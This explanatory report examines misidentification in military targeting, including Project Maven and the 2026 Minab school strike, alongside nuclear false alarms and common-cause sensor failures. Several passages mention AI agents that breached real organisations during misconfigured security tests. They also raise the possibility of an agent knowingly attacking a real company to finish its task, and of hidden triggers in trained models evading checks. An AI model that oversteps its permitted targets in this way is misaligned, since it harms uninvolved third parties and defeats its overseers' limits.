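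A classifier also does worse in conditions unlike its training examples. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Project Maven's software was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These figures are old for AI and cover one kind of object, so they are a poor guide to the software's current performance. They do show how much one system's accuracy can vary with the weather, which a single average would hide.

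Enemies can also exploit this weakness on purpose. Armies have long used inflatable tanks and wooden launchers to draw fire. In 2018, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern that made an image classifier label it a rifle from almost every angle, though it would not have fooled a person. For civilians, the worry is that an enemy could try to make something harmless look military to provoke a strike, then blame the other side for the atrocity.

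AI agents can mistake a civilian computer system for a permitted target, even when no images are involved. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions on computers. It has to judge which systems its instructions allow it to act on. If it mistakes a real company's server for part of an exercise, it may attack the server despite having described it accurately in every other respect.

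### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms when military objects are rare. In a hypothetical city of 10,000 buildings, 100 are military. A classifier that finds 95% of the military buildings and wrongly flags 2% of the others would find 95 military buildings and miss five, but it would also flag 198 civilian ones. Only about one in three of its 293 flags would be correct.

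Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its sign has appeared, produces the same answer without counting buildings:

share of flags that are right = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-flag rate)

With a base rate of 0.01, this is 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0198), or 0.32. Further invented cases show that the base rate often matters more than the quality of the software.

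| Military buildings among 10,000 | Civilian buildings wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 100 | 2% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | 2% | about 10 | about 200 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | about 10 | 91% |

Software that works well over a garrison town could be nearly useless over an ordinary city, where real targets are rarer. A supplier who advertises "95% accuracy" leaves out the two numbers a commander most needs, the false-positive rate and how common real targets are in the area. The problem is worse for missile warning, because real attacks are far rarer than military buildings.

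Human review can correct many of these errors. If a reviewer rejects nine out of ten false flags and loses only one true flag in twenty, about 90 true and 20 false flags remain, so roughly four out of five are correct. But the reviewer needs information that the classifier did not have, and time to use it. At ten minutes per flag, one person would need 49 hours to review the 293 buildings. A reviewer who has one minute per flag and consults the same database that supplied the classifier's training labels will probably approve most of the false flags.

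The example fits a search through many unknown buildings. It fits a planned strike on a listed site less well, because an analyst has already judged the site to be military, and the chance of error depends on how sound and how recent that judgment is.

### What a no-strike list adds

A no-strike list is a military database of hospitals, schools and other places that are protected from attack. Planners compare each proposed target with the list, and a match stops the proposal unless a senior authority finds that the place has lost its protection, for example because troops are firing from it. The list's main strength is that it doesn't depend on recognising a building, so a hospital that looks exactly like a barracks from above is still safe if somebody has entered its coordinates correctly.

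The list only slightly reduces the total number of errors. Suppose that 300 of the civilian buildings in the invented city are on it. The classifier would wrongly flag 2% of them, or six, and a complete list would remove all six. That leaves 192 false flags, and still only about a third of the remaining flags are right. The list protects the places where a mistake would be worst, but it does little for the shops, offices and homes that make up most of a city, and an ordinary company may not be on it.

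The list also has to be current and reach the people who fire. A new clinic is missing until someone reports it, and some aid organisations hesitate to give their coordinates to an army that might misuse them. A single pair of coordinates may not cover a compound with several buildings. Fixed coordinates cannot protect a moving ambulance or airliner, so crews depend on radio, transponders and published flight schedules instead.

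The list and the target database can also share a mistake. If the analysts who maintain both believe that a school is a barracks, the school will be among the targets and missing from the list, so comparing the two will reveal no conflict.

### An airliner, friendly jets and a hospital

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis air-defence computer tracked the airliner correctly, and the recorded data show a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code. But crew members in the control room reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them. US Navy investigators thought one operator had probably picked up a military code from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, which fighters also used.

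The consoles made the mistake easier because they gave altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare readings over time to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The captain ordered radio warnings, got no answer and approved the missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Navy investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. O'Connor (2026) likewise notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later inquiries, including one by Newsweek, attributed the shootdown to human error by an overwhelmed crew.

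In the Patriot cases of 2003, by contrast, the machine was wrong and people believed it. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their training had prepared them to, killing both airmen.

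On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander had meant only to ready the launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later criticised the identification equipment, the poor links between units and the degree of automation. It also pointed out how many chances for error there had been. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq fired only a handful of ballistic missiles, so even a very unlikely fault would probably cause a strike on a friendly aircraft eventually. The same base-rate problem arises when a system must tell military targets from civilian buildings.

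On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The medical charity had given the hospital's coordinates to the US military days earlier, and headquarters had them on its no-strike list. According to the US Central Command investigation, the crew had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing or the list on board, and a data link then failed.

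The crew meant to attack an Afghan intelligence building that the Taliban had seized. After they moved to a more distant orbit to avoid a suspected missile, the aircraft's targeting system pointed to an open field. The crew looked for a building that fitted the verbal description and settled on the hospital, some 400 metres from the intended target. When the aircraft came closer again, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the description. They sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing, and nobody there noticed that the coordinates were on the no-strike list.

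Aegis was right, but the Vincennes crew misread it. The Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification. The gunship's computer was wrong at first, and by the time it was right, the crew had stopped believing it. A rule to trust the machine would have helped in the Gulf but not in the Tornado case, where the crew needed to distrust it. In all three cases, nobody had an independent source that they had time to consult.

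### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that at least 123 of them were children, while UN investigators put the number at about 120.

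The only official findings published so far come from the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran. In September 2026 it found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had struck the school and that the attack was a war crime, as reported in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Its experts said the school was clearly identifiable as a civilian object and found no sign of military use. They concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply.

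The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in the city of Lamerd, which also damaged homes and a school. Centcom had said in March that American forces launched no strikes into the city that day. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission found that Iran's own security forces attacked hospitals and clinics while pursuing wounded protesters. Neither report lists the use of AI among the mission's findings.

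#### How the school got onto the list

The Pentagon had still not published its own investigation in late November, O'Connor notes. Lawmakers say that the general in charge submitted a first version in April and that Centcom has held it since (Egypt Independent, 2026). Most of what the public knows about the American side therefore comes from anonymous officials.

Their accounts agree on how the error began. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility.

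It is less clear what the planners looked at. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that they used seven-year-old satellite imagery in which the school did not appear. That imagery would date from about 2019, when the pitch and the walls were already there. Either it was older or of poorer quality than reported, or it showed the school and nobody recognised it.

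The UN mission adds that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times instead emphasise the site's old classification. Both accounts could be true, since a report of a commander would have seemed more believable at a site listed in the database as a Guard facility.

#### What the software did

Planners fed the entry into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. It merges more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff turn a list of possible targets into a plan of attack. Senior American officials said the Pentagon used it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Work on target lists took several minutes instead of hours. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day.

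Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained where that expectation came from. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

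The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a different account, which three people gave to CNN. They said the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did produce repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". If so, some of the software worked and people overrode it. The two accounts could both be true if the alerts appeared earlier, in a different program from the one the Centcom staff were relying on.

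In March, before most of these details emerged, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. The article's sources, former military officials and people who knew parts of the campaign, described the compound as a deliberate target, one that analysts choose long in advance and lawyers review. They said the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Comparing new satellite images with old ones, or simply searching the internet, could have revealed the school. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) that month also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

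The September account deserves more weight on how staff used Maven, because its sources took part in the investigation. But those sources also have interests to protect. Blaming a contractor's software, or staff cuts ordered from above, helps the people who approved the target. Palantir has a similar interest in blaming the data. Only the full report could show who saw which warning.

| Claim about AI and the school | Evidence | Standing |
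|---|---|---|
| Maven processed the entry and the school emerged as a first-day target | Officials involved in the investigation, in the Los Angeles Times | Well supported, though the Pentagon has not confirmed it |
| Staff wrongly expected Maven to catch old data | The same officials | Alleged. Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| Officials bypassed alerts about old intelligence | Three anonymous sources, in The New Arab's summary of CNN | Alleged |
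| A classifier looked at the school and labelled it military | None in these accounts | Unsupported. The label came from an old database entry |
| AI decided on the attack by itself | None in these accounts | Unsupported. Centcom's commander says that people made the final decisions |

The role of Anthropic's Claude is also disputed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. "Suggesting" a target and identifying a point of interest may describe the same output. Neither account connects Claude with the choice of the school.

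#### Would the strike have happened without AI?

Removing AI would not have corrected the database. The Belgrade bombing shows that an old address alone can cause a mistaken strike, and a human planner in 1999 who accepted the Minab entry without checking it would probably have approved the target too.

AI mattered more because of the pace it allowed. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. If a hypothetical 1% of database entries were wrong, the month's strikes would include 130 mistakes. Had each target list taken hours to prepare, the forces would have hit fewer places and had more time to check recent photographs. The software made this pace possible, but the reason for it was the White House's demand for an overwhelming opening attack.

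Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams, whose job was to catch such errors, by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team had gone from ten to one. These specialists map where civilians live and work around a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike it. None of them reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and officials could not tell whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

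AI might also have prevented the strike. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and for facts that would rule a target out. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these had already caught some anomalies. This is a single anonymous claim without numbers, but the task suits software well, since people are slow at comparing dates, photographs and business listings. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

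The argument for strict separation is weaker in conventional targeting, because a ban on AI would remove a tool that speeds up the use of bad target entries but could also help find them. A narrower rule would address the cause of the Minab strike more directly, such as one forbidding a strike on any site whose entry nobody has checked against recent imagery, whether a person or a program proposed the target.

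### AI agents that reached real companies

Some AI agents with no connection to a weapon have acted against civilian organisations. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The testers had configured them wrongly, in some cases as early as April. An agent also reportedly reached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in 2026.

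Such a breach could happen in two ways. An agent might mistake a real company for a practice target, for example if its instructions describe everything within reach as simulated. That is misidentification in the same sense as at Minab, where the people firing also worked from a false description. Alternatively, an agent might correctly identify the company as real and continue because this helps it finish the task. Clearer labels would help only with the first failure. A badly configured test makes misidentification a more plausible explanation but does not prove it.

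None of these agents chose a missile target or was asked to tell civilians from combatants. The cases can't provide an error rate for military AI, and they are little help in judging image classifiers, which take no actions of their own. They are relevant to cyber operations because an armed force that sends an agent into an enemy's network would have to tell it where that network ends, and companies often rent space on the same cloud as a government. Anthropic's testers were specialists working on their own exercises, with no enemy trying to mislead them, and they still set the boundary wrongly. An agent in a war would probably face worse instructions and deliberate deception.

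An instruction to leave civilians alone works only if the agent recognises them. The safest boundary is therefore one the agent cannot cross however it classifies a target, such as a network with no route to the outside.

### A red cross that machines can read

Medical units in war carry a red cross, red crescent or red crystal so that attackers can recognise them, but a painted emblem is not visible to someone attacking a server over a network. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, has been working since 2020 on a digital emblem that would mark the computers and networks of hospitals and of its own relief operations.

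In a 2022 study, the ICRC and its research partners considered several designs for a digital emblem to mark protected systems. One would put the emblem into the domain name system, the directory that turns web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. Another would build it into the numerical addresses themselves. A third, the Authentic Digital Emblem, developed by researchers in Zurich, uses cryptographic certificates. A hospital's computer sends out a signed statement that it is protected, and a government or another recognised authority signs another vouching for the hospital. Software that finds the emblem can check both signatures automatically to tell a genuine emblem from a forgery.

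The designers wanted attackers to be able to check for the emblem without revealing themselves, since no armed force would use a check that warned its enemy. Hospitals also had to be able to remove the emblem quickly, because it shows criminals and hostile states where the medical systems are, and some hospitals might judge it safer to go unmarked.

At their international conference in October 2024, governments and Red Cross and Red Crescent societies encouraged the ICRC to continue its work on a digital emblem. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on digital emblems. The emblem was still being designed at that point. To give the emblem the same legal standing as the painted cross, states would have to amend the rules annexed to Additional Protocol I, adopt a new protocol or make special agreements among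 themselves.

The emblem would suit AI agents well, because a developer can program an agent to check for a signature every time and stop when it finds one. But this works only if the developer includes the check, and an attacker who intends to harm a hospital could leave it out. Most companies would also not carry the emblem, and the Medicare portal might not either, since an insurance service may not count as a medical unit.

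A digital emblem gives no protection against a missile. According to the American investigation, the Kunduz hospital had no red cross or red crescent that the gunship's crew could easily see at night. A digital emblem on the hospital's servers would not have changed what they saw. It would help an aircrew, or a planner who enters a site into Maven, only if someone linked each emblem to a building and passed the coordinates to the people who keep the no-strike list.

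## Whether shared equipment can cause a false nuclear warning

The strikes on Kunduz and Minab began with wrong information about a particular building. Nuclear warning can also go wrong because of a fault in equipment that several parts of the command system share, even when every sensor works and nobody has mislabelled anything. Such faults put American nuclear forces on alert in 1961 and 1980 and sent fighters into the air in 1979. A similar fault apparently put an American emergency office on alert in 1965. Civilians also used the equipment that failed in 1961 and 1965, but the 1979 and 1980 faults were inside the military's own warning centre.

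### Dead phone lines and a blackout

Late in 1961, during the Berlin crisis, a signal board at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bomber force, showed a fault in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. The system's large northern radars, including one at Thule in Greenland, watched for missiles crossing the Arctic. Officers tried to call air defence headquarters in Colorado, but those lines were dead too. As Fryklund (1962) reported in *4-Minute Nightmare*, an article in the Washington Star, SAC had duplicate circuits that in theory made it impossible to lose both connections at once. The officers knew that an enemy might well begin an attack by destroying the radars. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, ordered all bombers on alert to move to the runways and be ready to take off.

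The lines came back after about four minutes, and the radars were unharmed. Fryklund found that the backup lines "all ran together at one point", where the trouble had occurred. The military then rerouted them so that they no longer met.

*Threatening Coincidence*, a later summary from the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, places the meeting point at a Colorado switch owned by the telephone company AT&T. It also credits a US bomber, which contacted one of the radar sites directly, with averting a response. Fryklund doesn't mention the bomber or name the carrier, so the evidence for a commercial link is weaker than the evidence that the lines shared a route.

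Silence alone caused the alert at SAC that morning, without any false message, because officers believed that separate lines could not fail together. If they had known that the lines met at one point, a broken switch would have seemed the most likely explanation. Losing a phone line or power supply usually just leaves commanders without information, but it can mislead them if they treat silence as a sign of attack.

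The Bomb Alarm System was a network of flash detectors near American bases and cities. Its display showed red for a nuclear flash and yellow for a detector that had lost power or contact. On 9 November 1965, a power failure blacked out much of the north-eastern United States. According to secondary accounts, circuit errors caused detectors in two cities to show red instead of yellow, and the federal Office of Emergency Planning went on full alert, though the armed forces apparently did not. This case deserves less weight than the other American cases, which have much better official records.

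### Simulated missiles on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command post in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack that was only a test scenario. The display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, and NORAD's staff could not tell immediately that the attack was false. NORAD's computer automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum, which a White House aide passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

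*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that the warning appeared at several command posts, so it did not look like a local glitch. But those posts were all showing output from the same NORAD computer, so their agreement was no extra evidence of an attack.

SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the infrared satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing that matched the display. Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to establish conclusively that the threat was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's formal assessment eight minutes after the test data appeared.

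Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, while Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the records, but he had reason to present the alarm as well contained.

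The false data in this accident were on NORAD's processed display, and the real sensors contradicted them. Lin's point that someone had to look beyond the sensor data to recognise the error therefore applies to the display but not to the sensors themselves. An AI that read only the display would probably have reported an attack, but one with direct access to the satellites and radars could have rejected the false data.

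The scenario behind the false warning came from software for testing the computers, and nobody could explain how it had reached the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). It therefore calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that tests could not reproduce the exact failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

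Brown had assured Carter that test data could not be mistaken for real data again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that it happened twice in two days four months later. On 5 March, a computer at a new radar site on the west coast processed a simulated target as real. The next day, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia, acting on a mistaken order, set a switch to the wrong position. Generals were monitoring both tests, and no forces reacted.

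As a more lasting remedy, the Air Force built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. The facility worked like the main system, so programmers no longer had to test new software on the computers used to detect an attack.

### Twos in place of zeros

NORAD constantly sent test messages to SAC, the Pentagon and an alternate command centre to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A small computer prepared them for transmission. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in that computer began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

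At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200, and in less than two minutes SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Brown described the next half-hour to Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Six minutes after the first alarm, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's display showed 200, and shortly afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all already landed.

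NORAD's own screen stayed clear because its data came by another route, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated for the Senate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), lists three clues that convinced the command posts of an error: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

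Even so, some of the response continued after the officers had recognised the mistake. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior commanders, to formally end the incident. Following normal procedures for such a conference, the airborne command post in the Pacific prepared to take off, and it left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers busy tracing stray data could have handled a real attack if one had followed. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

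After 3 June, NORAD added software to catch a repeat of the error. On 6 June, its technicians ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false numbers appeared again, the new software failed to stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time.

Four later changes dealt with the problem more directly:

- New software checked that each outgoing message matched the data that had entered the message system.
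- NORAD's staff got a display showing what the other command posts were receiving.
- The line checks no longer used the format of an attack warning, so a stray digit could not turn one into a report of missiles.
- SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with data arriving directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers, under most conditions.

Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA, wrote that during one of these alarms an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning. The aide reported first 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200, and called off the alarm a minute before Brzezinski intended to phone the president. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because SAC's alarm had begun at 2:26 that morning and 2,200 consists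 of twos and zeros. If so, a faulty chip may have brought the alarm within a minute of reaching the president.

### Rarer than sensor errors, but harder to dismiss

The sensors produced far more false indications than the shared computers did. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America. Officers usually dismissed the threat at that level. Only two detections led to a threat assessment conference: a rocket body falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles.

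The 1979 test data and the chip fault of 3 June led to the other two such conferences. GAO adds a fifth for 6 June, but Brown mentions only a lower-level one that day. The records describe six faults in computers or test procedures during this period, including the two in March and a six-second false display on 28 May. About one in three therefore reached the more serious level, compared with about one in seventy of the detections. The comparison is rough because nobody systematically recorded minor computer errors before June 1980, but it fits the way the faults worked. A corrupted central computer can display a whole attack, whereas a puzzling heat signal is a single ambiguous report that officers can check against others.

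### A research rocket and a solar storm

Officers can also misread a harmless event even when all their equipment is working. On 25 January 1995, a Norwegian and American team launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Its altitude and range looked to Russian officers like those of a Trident II, a missile carried by American submarines. Norway's foreign ministry had announced the launch a month earlier, but the notice never reached the warning crew, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket's path with his commanders.

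Sources disagree about how dangerous this was. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. It also cites several sources for the view that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake. One of them, a former Russian diplomat, confirmed that the briefcase was used. The Nuclear Museum quotes the former CIA director James Woolsey, who told Congress that there had been some sort of alert but not a full strategic one. The view that the incident was less dangerous has better support, though Yeltsin's own statement leaves little doubt that the warning reached him.

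The American military had a comparable scare on 23 May 1967, when a solar storm disrupted several of its surveillance radars at once. Space.com's *How a 1967 Solar Storm Nearly Led to Nuclear War* recounts that the Air Force suspected Soviet jamming and was preparing for war until its space-weather forecasters identified the cause. The radars could have failed together even on separate networks, because they were all exposed to the same solar storm.

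In both cases, the information that could explain the alarm came from outside the warning sensors. Strict separation removes one source of error, but it can also block this information and make other errors harder to correct. A state that isolates its warning centre must therefore make sure that launch notices and space-weather forecasts still get in.

### When two sensors stop being two sources

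Dual phenomenology, the rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, worked in 1979 and 1980 because officers could see satellite and radar data that had not passed through the faulty computer. The rule protects much less against a common-cause failure, in which a single fault affects both sources of data.

Suppose a command post relies on two sensor chains, one infrared and one radar, each made up of a sensor, its software and its line to the command post. Each chain has a probability p = 0.001 of giving a false alarm during an eight-hour watch. If the chains are independent, the probability that both give a false alarm in the same watch is p², or one in a million. With three watches a day, that would happen about once in 900 years.

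Now suppose that 5% of each chain's false alarms come from a fault that hits both. If β is that share, the formula becomes:

probability that both are wrong = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here βp is the chance of a shared fault, and the squared term is the chance of two separate faults in the same watch. The total is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 51 in a million. A double false alarm now happens about once every 18 years instead of once every 900, and shared faults account for nearly all of the risk.

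The value of a second alarm as evidence falls by a similar factor. If two chains are independent and one gives a false alarm, the chance that the other does too is only one in a thousand, so agreement between them is strong evidence of a real attack. If the chains share 5% of their faults, that chance rises to about one in twenty.

| False-alarm probability of each chain | Share of faults in common | Watches with both wrong, per million |
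|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 11 |
| 0.001 | 5% | 51 |
| 0.001 | 20% | 201 |
| 0.0001 | 5% | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 50% | 50 |

Infrared and radar sensors rely on different physics, but this guards against a shared false alarm only at the point of detection. Software then turns the raw signals into tracks, a network carries the tracks to a command centre, and a computer combines them on a screen. If one network carries both sets of tracks, somebody who can alter its traffic can make both show the same false attack. A flaw in a shared AI model could have the same effect.

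A model can also make the sensors less independent without malfunctioning. Suppose a false satellite alert raises the model's estimate of the chance of an attack. The model may then classify a faint radar track as a warhead when it would otherwise have classified it as debris. The screen would show two sensors in agreement, but the radar result would partly repeat the satellite's error.

Sensors can remain independent even when their data is combined. Sunlight on a cloud still produces no radar track, and a well-designed model would count the missing track as evidence against an attack. The number of faults the two chains share therefore depends on the design, and engineers would have to measure it. They could put false data into one chain at a time and see whether the model's reading of the other chain changes. This would reveal some shared faults, but not those that appear only in untested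 conditions.

### What AI would change

AI could greatly reduce the number of false alarms. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, NORAD held 3,703 routine conferences on matters other than threatening or ambiguous launches, plus 147 on possible threats. Hart and Goldwater note that the satellites also detected heat from sources other than missiles. A classifier trained on years of such events might dismiss most of them sooner. Software could also check each alarm against space weather and announced launches, which might have helped in 1967 and 1995.

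The last two rows of the table show how sharing could cancel the benefit of AI. If AI made each chain ten times less likely to give a false alarm and the share of common faults stayed at 5%, both chains would give a false alarm in five watches per million. If the same model read both sensors and half of the remaining faults were common, the figure would be 50, almost the same as before the improvement. The staff would see a tenth as many false alarms from each chain and might trust the system more, although a convincing double alarm would be about as likely as before. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones for an AI-enabled warning system.

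AI could also make a false warning more believable. The chip fault made missile counts jump about and differ between command posts, which helped officers recognise the error. An AI system that merges reports into one picture might hide such inconsistencies, and any summary it wrote for commanders might leave out the conflict between the display and the sensors. A designer could avoid this by making the system show disagreements prominently and by giving officers a direct view of the sensor data that the model cannot alter.

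The 1980 repairs show why it is hard to decide how much the command posts should share. NORAD temporarily switched to a backup computer that gave every command centre the same information. This let NORAD see what the others saw, but it also removed the disagreement between posts that had helped to expose the fault. However, in 1986 GAO warned that because the main command centres did not process data identically, their assessments of a real attack could differ and cause momentary confusion about its size.

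Corrupted data would be harder to find in a trained model than in the equipment of 1980. Technicians eventually traced the false twos to one chip. A corrected program can also check whether a message has changed while being sent, but a hidden trigger in a trained model could escape such checks.

Developers would also need large amounts of simulated attack data to train AI for early warning. Simulated data reached live warning systems in November 1979 and twice in March 1980. A state training such AI would handle far more of it, so it would have even more reason to keep training and testing physically separate from the live system.

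### Old equipment and no launches

One counterargument is that the alarms came from old technology and never led to a launch. *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, by the defence analyst Peter Huessy, uses Hart and Goldwater's findings to rebut the claim that false warnings nearly took the United States to war. The senators wrote that the country had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. Starting the bombers' engines was a precaution that let them escape an attack, and senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before the bombers could carry one out. No American alarm had ever reached a missile attack conference, the stage that brings in the president.

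GAO described the same period differently to Congress in 1985, saying that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". GAO and the senators may both be right, because a premature reaction could mean bombers taking off in response to a false alarm, which is dangerous but far short of nuclear war.

The absence of a launch is weak evidence on its own. Even if each of the five alarms from 1961 to 1995 had carried a 10% risk of a launch, there would still have been a 59% chance of no launch. The records of 1979 and 1980 are more reassuring because they show that several people at different command posts recognised the error within minutes.

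They were also fortunate that the sensors had detected nothing. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that a false alert during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis could have gone much worse. In March 1980, less than three months before the chip fault, the Soviet Union launched four missiles that led to a threat assessment conference. If both had happened on the same night, the satellites would have detected real launches, and officers would have lost their best reason for dismissing the numbers on the screen.

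The point about old technology is partly right. None of these alarms involved a trained model, so they cannot be used to estimate how often AI would fail. But modern equipment can still route backup lines through a single switch or mix test data with live data. In a 1985 summary, GAO reported that NORAD had addressed the causes it knew about but that "the false events have not stopped".

The record supports some parts of strict separation more than others. Keeping AI out would have prevented none of these alarms. Moving command off civilian infrastructure might have prevented the 1961 and 1965 alarms, but not those of 1979 or 1980, which began on military computers. The Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use the same standard computers as other commands, and GAO found those computers inadequate for missile warning. But GAO traced the false alarms to faulty procedures and missing software checks,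 which a completely separate system could also have.

The other side's reaction is harder to judge from American records. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, starting a chain reaction. An official would not rule this out and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

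## Whether attacks on shared clouds and satellites could start a nuclear escalation

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were peacetime accidents, but in a war an enemy might deliberately damage equipment that nuclear and conventional forces share, intending only to weaken the conventional forces. The country under attack could mistake the damage for the start of a nuclear strike, even if no AI were involved. Such a mistake is a serious possibility if missile-warning satellites are attacked, but no public evidence connects the commercial data centres that Iran hit in 2026 with nuclear command.

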